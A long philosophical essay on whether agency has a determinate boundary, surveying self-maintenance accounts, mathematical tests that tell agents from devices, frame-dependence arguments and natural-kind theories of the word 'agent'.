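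In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus. Exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet costs her 10, so walking in the rain is worth −5 and walking in the dry is worth 5. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected value of walking is

(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3.

She should take the bus if its expected value is higher. Adlam and colleagues assume only that deliberation has roughly this form, not that people actually do the calculation. They argue that an agent deliberating this way has to try out each action on a fresh copy of its model. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so they conclude that no purely quantum system could be an agent in this sense. Whether or not they are right, the boundary they propose doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the system.

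Requiring an agent to compare courses of action also draws a very different boundary. A bacterium responds to its surroundings but, as far as anyone knows, never compares courses of action, so it is not an agent in this sense. A robot taxi that scores several routes and takes the best one is an agent, even if it has no stake in arriving. Block's look-up machine would not be an agent, because it finds its replies without comparing them.

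### Levels and profiles

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) distinguish four levels rather than a single threshold: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and determining one's own actions in the strong sense that philosophers often associate with free will. They accept that researchers may differ about which level should be called "agency". They also report Simon McGregor's complaint that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues are hard to express mathematically.

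A ladder of levels implies that we can rank agents. Chai and Railton think that the higher levels are hard to place on a single scale, so they give each agent a profile with seven dimensions instead:

- representing the environment, oneself and one's options
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours
- choosing between them
- planning and monitoring oneself over time
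- learning from results that differ from what one expected
- doing all this without outside control

Chai and Railton describe a sponge larva that can't plan but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds somewhere to settle, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts work when it detects enough dust. Both score low on the dimensions of agency, but they see little reason to deny that the larva and the robot are agents, unlike a grain of sand that the current tosses about. The larva might score higher than the robot on one dimension and lower on another, and then there would be no answer as to which is more of an agent.

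Their lower limit for agency is blurred. A motion-sensitive light switch responds to its surroundings in a fixed way, and they call this the most basic form of agency, though they remark that we don't think of the switch as having much. To classify the switch as an agent or not, we must decide how much agency is enough. We could avoid vagueness by stipulating a minimum score, but the profile gives us no basis for choosing one.

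### One boundary or several?

Chai and Railton's seven dimensions do not include self-maintenance. The last dimension, autonomy, is freedom from outside control, and a system could have plenty of it without making or repairing anything. So Chai and Railton are measuring a different property from the one Barandiaran and colleagues define, not the same property in finer gradations.

Self-maintenance and the ability to compare options are separate properties. People have both, but the bacterium only maintains itself and the taxi only compares options. Adlam and colleagues don't claim that there is a single correct notion of agency, and they allow that different fields may need different ones, so their view doesn't require them to object to calling bacteria agents. If we called the bacterium a self-maintainer and the taxi a chooser, most of the apparent disagreement would disappear.

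Some of the disagreement would remain, because Barandiaran and colleagues claim to have found what makes something a *genuine* agent, and Frankfurt gives a reason to expect that there is such a property. If the contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders and people, one property ought to explain it in both. Comparing options is a poor candidate, since a spider can surely walk across a table without considering an alternative. Self-maintenance is a better candidate for spiders, but it isn't obviously what distinguishes the woman who raises her arm from one whose arm is moved. Frankfurt's notion of guidance fits both cases. It may also fit a mechanical spider that steers itself round obstacles, which Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude, so there is still room to disagree about whether that machine is an agent.

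### A being with no fixed organisation

These accounts also differ about a being that keeps no particular structure. A caterpillar is a mild example. Inside the chrysalis, it breaks down much of its body and builds a butterfly, but its metabolism never stops. It can still meet the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires it to maintain some of its processes at each stage, but not the same ones throughout. A hyperplastic agent that changed gradually could also meet the definition. If it replaced all its processes at once, the change would maintain none of them, so it would not count as an act under the definition. Something might act afterwards, but we would have little reason to call it the same agent.

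Chai and Railton could describe such a being by a profile that keeps changing. It might score poorly on planning and learning, since it has to remember a plan to use it and hold an expectation long enough to find out it was wrong. Adlam and colleagues could count it as an agent whenever it models its options and chooses the best. But they assume for simplicity that an agent's values are fixed. If one of its options is to change what it values, they would need to specify whether "the best" means best by its present values or by the values it will have afterwards.

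Roden came to think that a hyperplastic being has only its hyperplasticity to maintain. If he is right, an account of agency based on self-maintenance cannot help us decide whether the being is an agent. Staying hyperplastic means remaining an *agent* of a certain kind, so we would have to know what an agent is before we could say whether the being was maintaining itself.

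## Can a mathematical definition pick out agents without an observer?

Self-maintenance is hard to apply to anything without a metabolism. A chess program has no body to maintain, yet it seems to pursue a goal. Several researchers, most of them in artificial intelligence, have instead tried to define agents by the mathematical form of their behaviour. If they succeed, we could calculate whether a system is an agent, however strange it seems to us. The difficulty is that every possible behaviour is a perfect way of pursuing some goal.

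### A goal for everything

The proof takes only a few lines. Let π be a system's policy, the rule that gives the action it takes in each state. Now define a reward function, which gives every action in every state a score:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and *R*(*s*, *a*) = 0 otherwise.

The system always does what it does, so it scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum. No other policy could earn a higher total, so the system pursues this goal perfectly. The proof uses no facts about the system, so it applies to a person and also to a stone whose goal is to lie where it is lying.

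Random behaviour needs a different construction, in which the reward is 0 whatever happens. Every behaviour then earns the same total, so every behaviour is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed this problem in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what someone wants from their behaviour.

These goals look like cheating, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't exclude them by preferring simple explanations, even when the agent is a person. What a person does depends on how she plans as well as on what she wants. For example, a man who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy.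 Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose we had the true account of what a woman wants and how she plans. A short addition to the program would work out everything she does, and another would turn the result into any of these absurd accounts:

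- She wants nothing, and would behave the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants at every moment to do exactly what she is doing, and always succeeds.
- She would rather do anything else at every moment, and always makes the worst choice.

So an absurd account never has to be much longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true account is probably a good deal longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that reversing both the woman's desires and her planning gives an account about as simple as the true one, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

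They conclude that people who agree about what others want must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not get these assumptions from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption.

Their result concerns which goals a person has, but it also bears on whether she has any, because the first absurd account assigns her none. If an account without goals need never be much longer than one with them, this kind of simplicity gives us little reason to call anything an agent.

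### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the hypothesis "agent" compete with another one. We describe a device, in their sense, by saying directly how it responds to its inputs. We describe an agent by naming a goal and assuming that it usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Each description gives a probability to what the system does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the odds:

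P(agent | behaviour) ÷ P(device | behaviour) = [P(agent) ÷ P(device)] × [P(behaviour | agent) ÷ P(behaviour | device)].

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose we observe a system ten times. The agent description gave each thing it did a probability of 0.9, and the device description gave each a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole record is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.349, on the first description and 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.107, on the second. If we began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the probability of "agent" is now

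0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.107) ≈ 0.76.

If we began by giving "agent" a probability of only 0.1, it is

(0.1 × 0.349) ÷ (0.1 × 0.349 + 0.9 × 0.107) ≈ 0.27.

Two observers could therefore see the same behaviour, use the same descriptions, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the system is an agent. If the pattern continued, they would come to agree. After a hundred such observations, both would be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it was an agent.

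The test handles the trivial goals fairly well. If the reward is always 0, no action is better than another, so describing the system as an agent yields only random guesses about what it will do. A goal that fits the behaviour exactly has to contain a description of that behaviour, so it is no simpler than a description of the system as a device.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were reaching one of the balloons. They described devices using tables that gave the triangle's next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it. Starting from even odds, the test classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or followed the walls. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was nearly a thousand times as probable under the agent description as under the device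 description. The test classified it as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The verdict was clearly "agent" if the agent description allowed for changes of goal, and "device" if it didn't. So the verdict can depend on what we think agents are like, as well as on how common we think they are.

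The triangle also made a hundred random moves, and the test gave "device" a probability of 0.92. But both descriptions predicted the moves slightly worse than giving each of the four directions a one-in-four chance would have. The test only compares the two descriptions with each other, so it can favor one even when both predict badly.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its networks proposes moves just by reacting to the position on the board. Describing this network as a device would mean listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary numerical settings, whereas describing it as an agent takes only a few words, "it wants to win". On their view, then, something can be an agent without planning.

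The test becomes harder to set up when we consider every possible device, as a fully general test should. Some devices calculate the best way to reach a goal, so every agent can also be described as a device of that sort. The device description is longer only by the length of a fixed planning program, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed that length, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising device descriptions that take a long time to compute. But if agent descriptions aren't penalised for planning time, this may make everything look like an agent, so they suggest also doubling the penalty on long descriptions of goals. They choose these penalties to keep the comparison fair, and nothing in the observed system determines them. They accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

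Other definitions also leave something for an observer to choose. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that comes in degrees. It takes the most random policy that achieves a given goal to a certain extent, and measures how well that policy predicts what the system does. If the goal rewards everything equally, the most random policy acts purely by chance and predicts nothing. But a goal that rewards only what the system actually does would predict its behavior perfectly, so someone has to decide which goals to consider.

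*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. A POMDP is a decision problem in which one must act without knowing the full state of the world. The check has a definite answer for any given system and problem, but someone has to supply the problem.

### Changing the consequences

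In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues make two objections to Orseau and colleagues' test. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has such a short description that naming a goal can't shorten it. The test is also based only on what a system actually does, so an accident can pass as purposeful, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

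Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the idea with a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

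(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. So it goes right. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. It will start going left. It will also start going left if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips.

Researchers can find out what the mouse wants by breaking the links between the ice, the mouse's position and the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got any cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. So it cares about its position only as a means to cheese.

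Kenton and colleagues think whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what we count as part of the system. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that have finished learning. AlphaGo's network is probably not an agent by itself under their definition, although Orseau and colleagues treat it as a good candidate.

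The definition seems too broad if it includes the process of creation. A hammer's designers would have changed it if nails were softer, so the hammer and its designers together also qualify as an agent, though presumably only because the designers are agents. Natural selection would have given birds different wings if the air were thinner, even though no designer was involved.

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like the ones on the mouse correctly identify the agents in a system if five assumptions hold. One is that agents always choose what is best for them. Another is that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, which comes close to assuming the definition. The theorem therefore shows how to find agents if the definition is right, but gives no independent reason to accept the definition. Where the assumptions fail, the method can make mistakes, such as counting a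 person and a robot assistant with the same goal as one agent.

The experiments also require the system to notice that something has changed. We can tell a person or train a mouse, but we might not know how to inform a radical alien. If it didn't adapt, we wouldn't know whether it couldn't adapt or hadn't noticed the change. Still, the definition concerns what the system *would* do, and there could be a fact about that even if nobody could run the experiment. Scylla, who thinks there could be agents we can't recognise, needed some feature that would make them agents, and a disposition to adapt is a plausible candidate.

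### Four choices

Before Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent, someone has to choose which variables to put in the model. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse will seem to want to be on the right-hand square for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the "frame".

Samengo (2017) makes a similar point about boundaries in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, using a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A demon controls a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, so all the gas ends up on the left, wherever it started. For Samengo, a process is goal-directed if many different starting states lead to a few final ones, so the gas has the goal of filling the left chamber. But the demon remembers where each molecule came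 from. If we count its memory as part of the system, different starting states still lead to different final states, and the system no longer has a goal. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw their boundaries. Her definition of a goal is broad, though. Few people would call a freezing pond goal-directed, but it meets the definition because many different arrangements of water end up as ice.

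Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to find boundaries in a system's own workings. He defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Finding the front half of a live cat, for example, makes it more likely that the back half is there too. But he notes that soap bubbles also have this property, and he leaves it to others to define goals. His method also starts from a given set of variables, which someone still has to choose.

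The most general claim of this sort comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how systems learn from rewards. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but divide normativity into having a goal and adapting to reach it. They then argue that we can't tell whether a system has any of the four resulting properties until we have made a choice.

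| Property | What it requires | What we have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
| Source of action | The system produces its own actions | Which variables to use in a causal model |
| Normativity | The system has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful |
| Adaptivity | The system's inputs change what it does in pursuit of the goal | Which changes count |

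Their example for individuality comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When someone feels her way with a stick, we can treat the stick as part of her or of her surroundings. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' remark about variables.

For normativity, they imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could call that its goal, just as we could say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a principle, such as that goals should be simple or that attributing them to a system should be useful.

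Adaptivity is similar. A program might follow a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input. It adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but not in the sense that its rule changes.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame. They consider the choices arbitrary because the system doesn't determine them. Even if we knew everything the broken thermostat does, we would still need a principle from elsewhere to say whether it has a meaningful goal. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave defining frames precisely and proving the claim to later work.

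### Velocity depends on a frame too

Something can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are objective. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, and some facts, such as whether she bumps into another passenger, are the same in both frames.

Agency is like velocity in that, once we have chosen the variables, there is a fact about whether a system would adapt to a change. But physicists can convert velocities from one frame to another and say which frames are legitimate. Nobody has a general rule for converting verdicts about agency, and Abel and colleagues leave open how we should choose a frame. If we allow every frame, hardly any verdict will hold in all of them. Nearly everything is an agent in a frame that accepts trivial goals and counts any response as adaptation,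 while a frame that counts no change as adaptation rules out agents entirely.

Abel and colleagues' argument allows that some verdicts might hold in every *reasonable* frame. They say that "nearly all" agents have many plausible boundaries, and that "there exist" cases in which two plausible sets of variables give different results. Other cases may give the same result in every plausible frame. Agency also need not vary just because the four properties do. Similarly, in relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the distance *x* and the time *t* between two events, but they agree about *c*<sup>2</sup>*t*<sup>2</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is the speed of light.

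The woman with the stick seems to be an agent in every reasonable frame. She is one whether or not we count the stick as part of her. If we draw the boundary around her left elbow, we will probably find no agent, but that result is about her elbow rather than about her. Abel and colleagues accept that boundaries may be a special case for this reason, but say that their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone. If we leave some of the things she cares about out of our model, we may misidentify her goals and still find an agent. If we leave out everything she affects, we will find no agent, but that doesn't count against her agency, because the model omits what we would need to detect it. She adapts by any sensible standard, because she reacts to what she feels with the stick and gets better at using it.

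A stone isn't an agent in any of these frames unless we accept trivial goals. Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include its designers, and Orseau and colleagues think it is about equally simple to describe as an agent or as a device. Agency could therefore depend on the frame for thermostats but not for people or stones.

There may also be facts about a system's structure that don't depend on how we describe it. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any system, however built or trained, that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate model of its environment. This proof isn't enough to define the whole boundary of agency, because a simple agent might never attempt such a task, and we would have to decide how long and complex the tasks should be.

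The number of agents can change with the frame even when there is clearly at least one. Some learning programs have two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained only to get a high score from the critic, and the critic only to predict accurately, yet together they pursue the reward. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model, and regard both models as accurate. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain that the coarser model is legitimate because it leaves out detail but preserves the causal relations in the detailed model. This is at least a partial rule for moving between frames, and it might help with firms and their directors.

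### Are some frames better?

Some frames are clearly bad. Kenton and colleagues describe a tempting model of the actor and critic in which only the critic is an agent. This model falsely implies that the system isn't trying to affect the reward. Samengo likewise thinks that people who see purposes everywhere will predict badly. If the demon sometimes stopped working, anyone who thought the gas wanted to be on the left would make wrong predictions at those times.

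Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as an agent when they can successfully predict what it does by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They point out that crediting something with a constant reward never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no real predictions. So they call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour would differ in at least two situations. This excludes the stone but not a hinge that turns less freely in a damp climate, which we would also want to exclude. Any behaviour, including the hinge's, is consistent with a constant reward, so we still need some restriction on goals.

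Predictive success also depends on who is predicting. Orseau and colleagues note that whether we should treat something as an agent depends on what we already know and how efficiently we can use each type of explanation. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would predict people no better by considering their goals.

We could account for this by asking which description predicts best for a given amount of computation. Treating a person as an agent would probably predict best for any observer with realistic limits. Treating a stone as an agent never would, and for a thermostat the two descriptions would predict about equally well. Whether something counts as an agent would then be relative to an amount of computation, much as velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but it wouldn't depend on how humans interpret things.

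A test like this could also detect some agents that people would miss. Suppose an alien's goal is so strange that describing it takes 100 more binary digits than describing the alien as a device. If each extra digit halves the initial probability, the initial odds against "agent" are 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. In the illustration with 0.9 and 0.8, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of "agent" by 1.125, so "agent" would become the more probable description after about 590 observations. But if the alien adopted an equally strange new goal every few hundred observations, "agent" would never become more probable, even if the alien pursued each goal as well as before.

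## Does the word "agent" name a kind with an essence?

Anyone who tries to define agency mathematically has to choose what to measure, but nobody had to make such a choice for gold. People used words for gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons, and they were talking about the same metal all along. If "agent" works the same way, what counts as an agent may depend on something nobody has discovered yet, and we wouldn't get to choose where agency ends.

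Philosophers call groupings like gold "natural kinds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts them with conventional kinds, whose boundaries people set. An essentialist about a kind thinks that all and only its members share some property, and that having this property makes them members.

### Meaning more than you know

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam changed how many philosophers think about words that name kinds. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, argues against the traditional view that to understand a word is to be in a state of mind that settles what the word applies to.

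Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so an Earthman called Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts. Yet Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" applied only to H<sub>2</sub>O, while his duplicate's applied only to XYZ. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth in 1750 and called the liquid in its lakes "water", he would have been wrong.

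Putnam explains this by looking at how people teach the word. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, which may take any amount of research to answer. The speaker also assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people call water. If it contains gin, she will withdraw the definition and fall back on another.

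Some words also depend on experts. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees are identical, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because other speakers know the difference. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate. But Oscar had no experts to rely on in 1750, so a word can have an extension that none of its users can recognise.

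### Pointing at agents

Suppose we explain "agent" by pointing at people, dogs and spiders, and saying that an agent is whatever shares their nature. A radical alien would then be an agent if it shared that nature, even if no human could ever find out. This would answer Charybdis, who asked how a concept could be true of things it can't be applied to.

On this view, we could also use our attribution practice to choose the samples, even though being interpretable isn't what makes them agents. Kriegel, in *Brentano on the Concept and Nature of Mind*, finds the same structure in the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. On Kriegel's reading, we identify mental things by our ability to perceive them inwardly, but their underlying nature is intentionality.

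Sims (2019), in *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*, argues that the concept of an agent does work like this. Infants pick out agents by an automatic mechanism, which he thinks needs a simple forerunner of the adult concept, one that refers to agents directly rather than by describing them. He then argues by elimination that the adult concept still refers to the same things. If he is right, philosophers should look to the relevant sciences to find out what agents are, rather than try to analyse action into beliefs, desires and causes. He points out that people attack the causal theory of action with cases like Davidson's climber, in which its conditions hold but nobody seems to have acted, and that this makes sense only if the theory is about what "action" means.

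The mechanism also responds to cardboard triangles. Sims replies that the concept's reference can depend on only the cases the mechanism gets right. But to identify those cases, we seem to need to know already what an agent is. He could appeal to evolution, since the mechanism presumably survived because it helped our ancestors notice predators, prey and one another. These were all animals, though, so the same history would fit a concept of animals just as well.

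Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argues that Kripke's and Putnam's standard arguments show that kind words don't refer by description, but not that these words are rigid, meaning that each stands for the same kind in every possible world. Someone who wants to know which merely possible beings are agents would also need to show that "agent" is rigid.

### What the samples might have in common

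Even if "agent" works as Sims thinks, the samples may not share a single nature. The usual example of this problem is jade. Chinese carvers had worked one mineral, nephrite, for thousands of years before large quantities of another, jadeite, arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. The two look similar but differ chemically, and people now call both jade. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte has argued that in cases like this, earlier use of the word leaves open whether it applies to the new substance, and speakers have to decide. If some of our samples are agents because they maintain themselves and others because they compare options, "agent" may also cover more than one kind, and its earlier use may not settle which new cases count.

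The samples may also share no nature at all. The stars of Orion look like a group from here, but they lie at very different distances, and someone in another part of the galaxy would have no reason to group them. If agents were like this, Putnam's fallback conditions suggest that people would still call things agents if they looked and behaved enough like the samples. An interpretationist could then be right by default, because only this practice would be left to determine what the word applies to.

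A less obvious danger is that the samples share too much. People, dogs and spiders are all made of cells, maintain themselves, guide their own movements and had parents. Gold rings also have plenty in common, but we can narrow the question by saying "this *metal* is gold". It is harder to find such a word for agents. "Animal" would rule out robots without any argument, and "thing" is too broad to narrow the question.

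Frankfurt's spider is alive and made of cells even when a boy is moving its legs with strings, so being alive can't be all that makes its walking an action. But being alive might still be necessary. To find out, we would want a sample that guides itself but isn't alive, such as a robot, and people already disagree about whether robots belong among the samples.

The choice of samples can also decide the answer in advance. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to start with human intentional action, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. If every sample is human, the ability to speak may look like part of the nature they share.

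### Games

Perhaps agents have no shared nature. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall isn't trying to beat anyone. Patience can be won, but it has no opponent. He concluded that games are related by overlapping similarities, like members of a family, some of whom have the same nose and others the same walk.

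Elijah Millgram has made this claim about agents and actions. According to Walden, his main evidence is that interesting generalisations about action have turned out to have exceptions. For example, not every action makes progress towards some end point, and not every action divides into smaller ones. Walden replies that this may show only that nobody has found the right generalisation yet. We can be fairly confident that games have no hidden nature, because people made them up, but it is disputed whether agency is like games in this respect.

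Walden's reply seems right, since alchemists' failure to say what gold was didn't show that gold was like a game. But even if Millgram is right, it doesn't follow that agency lacks a determinate boundary. Suppose that each of Chai and Railton's seven dimensions were simply present or absent, and that a thing were an agent if it had at least four of the seven. There are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible combinations, and the number that qualify is

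35 + 21 + 7 + 1 = 64,

counting those with exactly four, five, six and seven of the features. No one feature belongs to every agent, because whichever you choose, there are agents that have four of the other six. Yet the boundary is perfectly sharp.

An essentialist might object that these agents do share a property, that of having at least four of the seven features. Wittgenstein called a similar move playing with words, since one could equally say that the continuous overlapping of a thread's fibres is something that runs through its whole length. The objection does show that it is easy to find *some* property shared by all and only the members of a kind. But essentialism is interesting only if that property explains something, as the number of protons in gold atoms explains why gold is heavy and doesn't rust.

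A kind can have a sharp boundary without an interesting essence, and having an essence doesn't guarantee a sharp boundary. Tall people, for example, are all taller than average by a good margin, and that is what makes them tall, but "a good margin" is vague.

### Cases that no definition foresees

Friedrich Waismann, who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, raised a different problem in 1945. He asked what we would say if a creature we had taken for a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. He also imagined a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Our definitions of "cat" and "gold" don't settle these cases because nobody thought of them. We could add a rule for each, but other unforeseen cases would always be possible. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, which more precise rules can remove.

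A hyperplastic agent is a surprise of this sort because it pursues ends, as people and dogs do, but has no lasting structure. Every familiar sample both pursues ends and has a lasting structure, so nobody has had to decide which of the two matters to being an agent.

If definitions settled what words apply to, open texture would leave many possible cases without an answer. On Putnam's account, these cases can still have answers. We could find out whether the radiating metal was the same metal as our samples, and it would be if the radiation came from an impurity. But comparison with samples won't always give an answer. If the metal's atoms had 79 protons and also a particle unknown to physics, there might be no fact about whether it was the same metal.

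So a term can have open texture even if Putnam's theory is right. This gives Roden a better case for indeterminacy than his own argument, which assumed that hyperplastic beings were agents. He could say that they have some of the properties the sample agents share but lack the others, and that our use of "agent" doesn't determine which of these properties something needs to be an agent.

Waismann's argument applies to cats and gold as well, so by itself it shows nothing special about agency. But the number of protons explains so much about gold that it is the obvious candidate for gold's nature, and only a very strange case would make us doubt this. People disagree about "agent" even in ordinary cases like the robot.

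Jacques Derrida argued more generally, in a 1971 lecture, that a sign must be repeatable even when whoever produced it is absent or dead, and in settings nobody planned for. A love letter, for example, can become evidence in a trial. Roden uses this idea to argue that no rule fixes all future uses of a word, so no rule we now follow settles what "agent" must apply to. The argument resembles the problem about plus and quus.

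But people can change how they use a word without changing what earlier speakers said with it. "Meat" once meant food of any kind, so a medieval cook who called bread "meat" was not mistaken.

Derrida could reply that our present use of a word doesn't settle which later uses keep its meaning and which change it. If that is true of "agent", it is also true of "hydrogen" and "prime number". Someone who accepts this for every word can say that agency has no determinate boundary, but she hasn't learned anything about agency in particular. The argument doesn't explain why it is easier to say whether a gas is hydrogen than whether a firm is an agent.

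### A history instead of an essence

The philosopher Manuel DeLanda, drawing on Gilles Deleuze, tries to do without essences. He explains what a thing is by the process that produced it and by its capacities. On this view, a species is a single large individual that came into existence at a certain time and may die out, and each tiger is a part of its species rather than an example of a timeless tiger essence. DeLanda also distinguishes a thing's properties from its capacities. A knife is sharp whatever is near it, but what it can do depends on other things, since it can cut bread but not steel. We could list a thing's properties, but a list of its capacities would never be complete.

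This suits Roden, whose disconnection thesis also appeals to history rather than to a human essence. But even if he and DeLanda are right that humans have no essence, it doesn't follow that agency has none. Humans have hearts, but whether humans have an essence has no bearing on whether all hearts pump. To infer that agency has no essence, we would need to assume that agency is part of being human or takes its nature from humanity, which Roden denies.

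If humans have no essence, we can't define agents as the beings that share it, which removes one reason for thinking that agency has a definite boundary. But Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, never defined agents that way.

Applying DeLanda's approach to agency gives mixed results. If agency depends on history, we have to decide whether Davidson's "Swampman" is an agent. Swampman is an exact copy of Davidson, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. It walks to his house and seems to start work on an article. Davidson thought that it would have no thoughts, because it lacked the right history, but many people find it easier to believe that it is acting. If agency depends on capacities instead, it may consist in a single capacity, such as the capacity to adapt to new consequences. All and only agents could share that capacity, in which case agency would have an essence after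 all, in the sense that matters here.

### Clusters and natural properties

Some philosophers want a kind to have more structure than a family resemblance but don't require a single essence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* matches essentialism to the chemical elements, clusters of properties to biological species, and promiscuous realism to psychiatric categories. Promiscuous realists think there are many equally real ways to sort the same things, and that the best one depends on your purpose.

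Richard Boyd developed the cluster view. Tigers typically have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, but an albino tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. These properties tend to occur together because of mechanisms such as common descent and interbreeding. For Boyd, the kind consists of both the cluster of properties and the mechanisms that hold it together. He accepted that there may be no fact about whether some borderline cases belong to a kind, and he thought this reflected how the world is rather than a fault in our definitions.

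Agency looks like a good candidate for a natural kind in Boyd's sense. Animals that sense their surroundings also tend to have goals, learn and steer their own movements. Natural selection favors having these abilities together, because seeing a lion rarely helps an animal that can't run away. Sims says he took much inspiration from Oisin Deery, who argued that free actions are a natural kind in this sense.

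The cluster view has to say how much the mechanisms that hold the cluster together matter. Engineers might build a machine with the whole cluster, held together by its design and training rather than by natural selection. If the mechanism is part of the kind, the machine belongs to a different kind, however closely it resembles an animal. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that such mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for what we want from natural kinds, and that the cluster's stability matters instead. On his view the machine could qualify as a member of the kind, but a hyperplastic agent might not, since its sensing, learning and planning could stop occurring together at any moment.

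David Lewis offered another way to decide between possible extensions. He thought some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities between things. Being green, for example, is more natural than being grue. Too many possible meanings fit the way people use a word, so he proposed that the word has the meaning with the best combination of naturalness and fit with use.

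These two requirements can conflict. In 1818, a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil, and many people at the time called whales fish. On Lewis's view, the jury may still have been wrong, because a meaning of "fish" that excluded whales would fit people's use slightly worse but would pick out a much more natural group.

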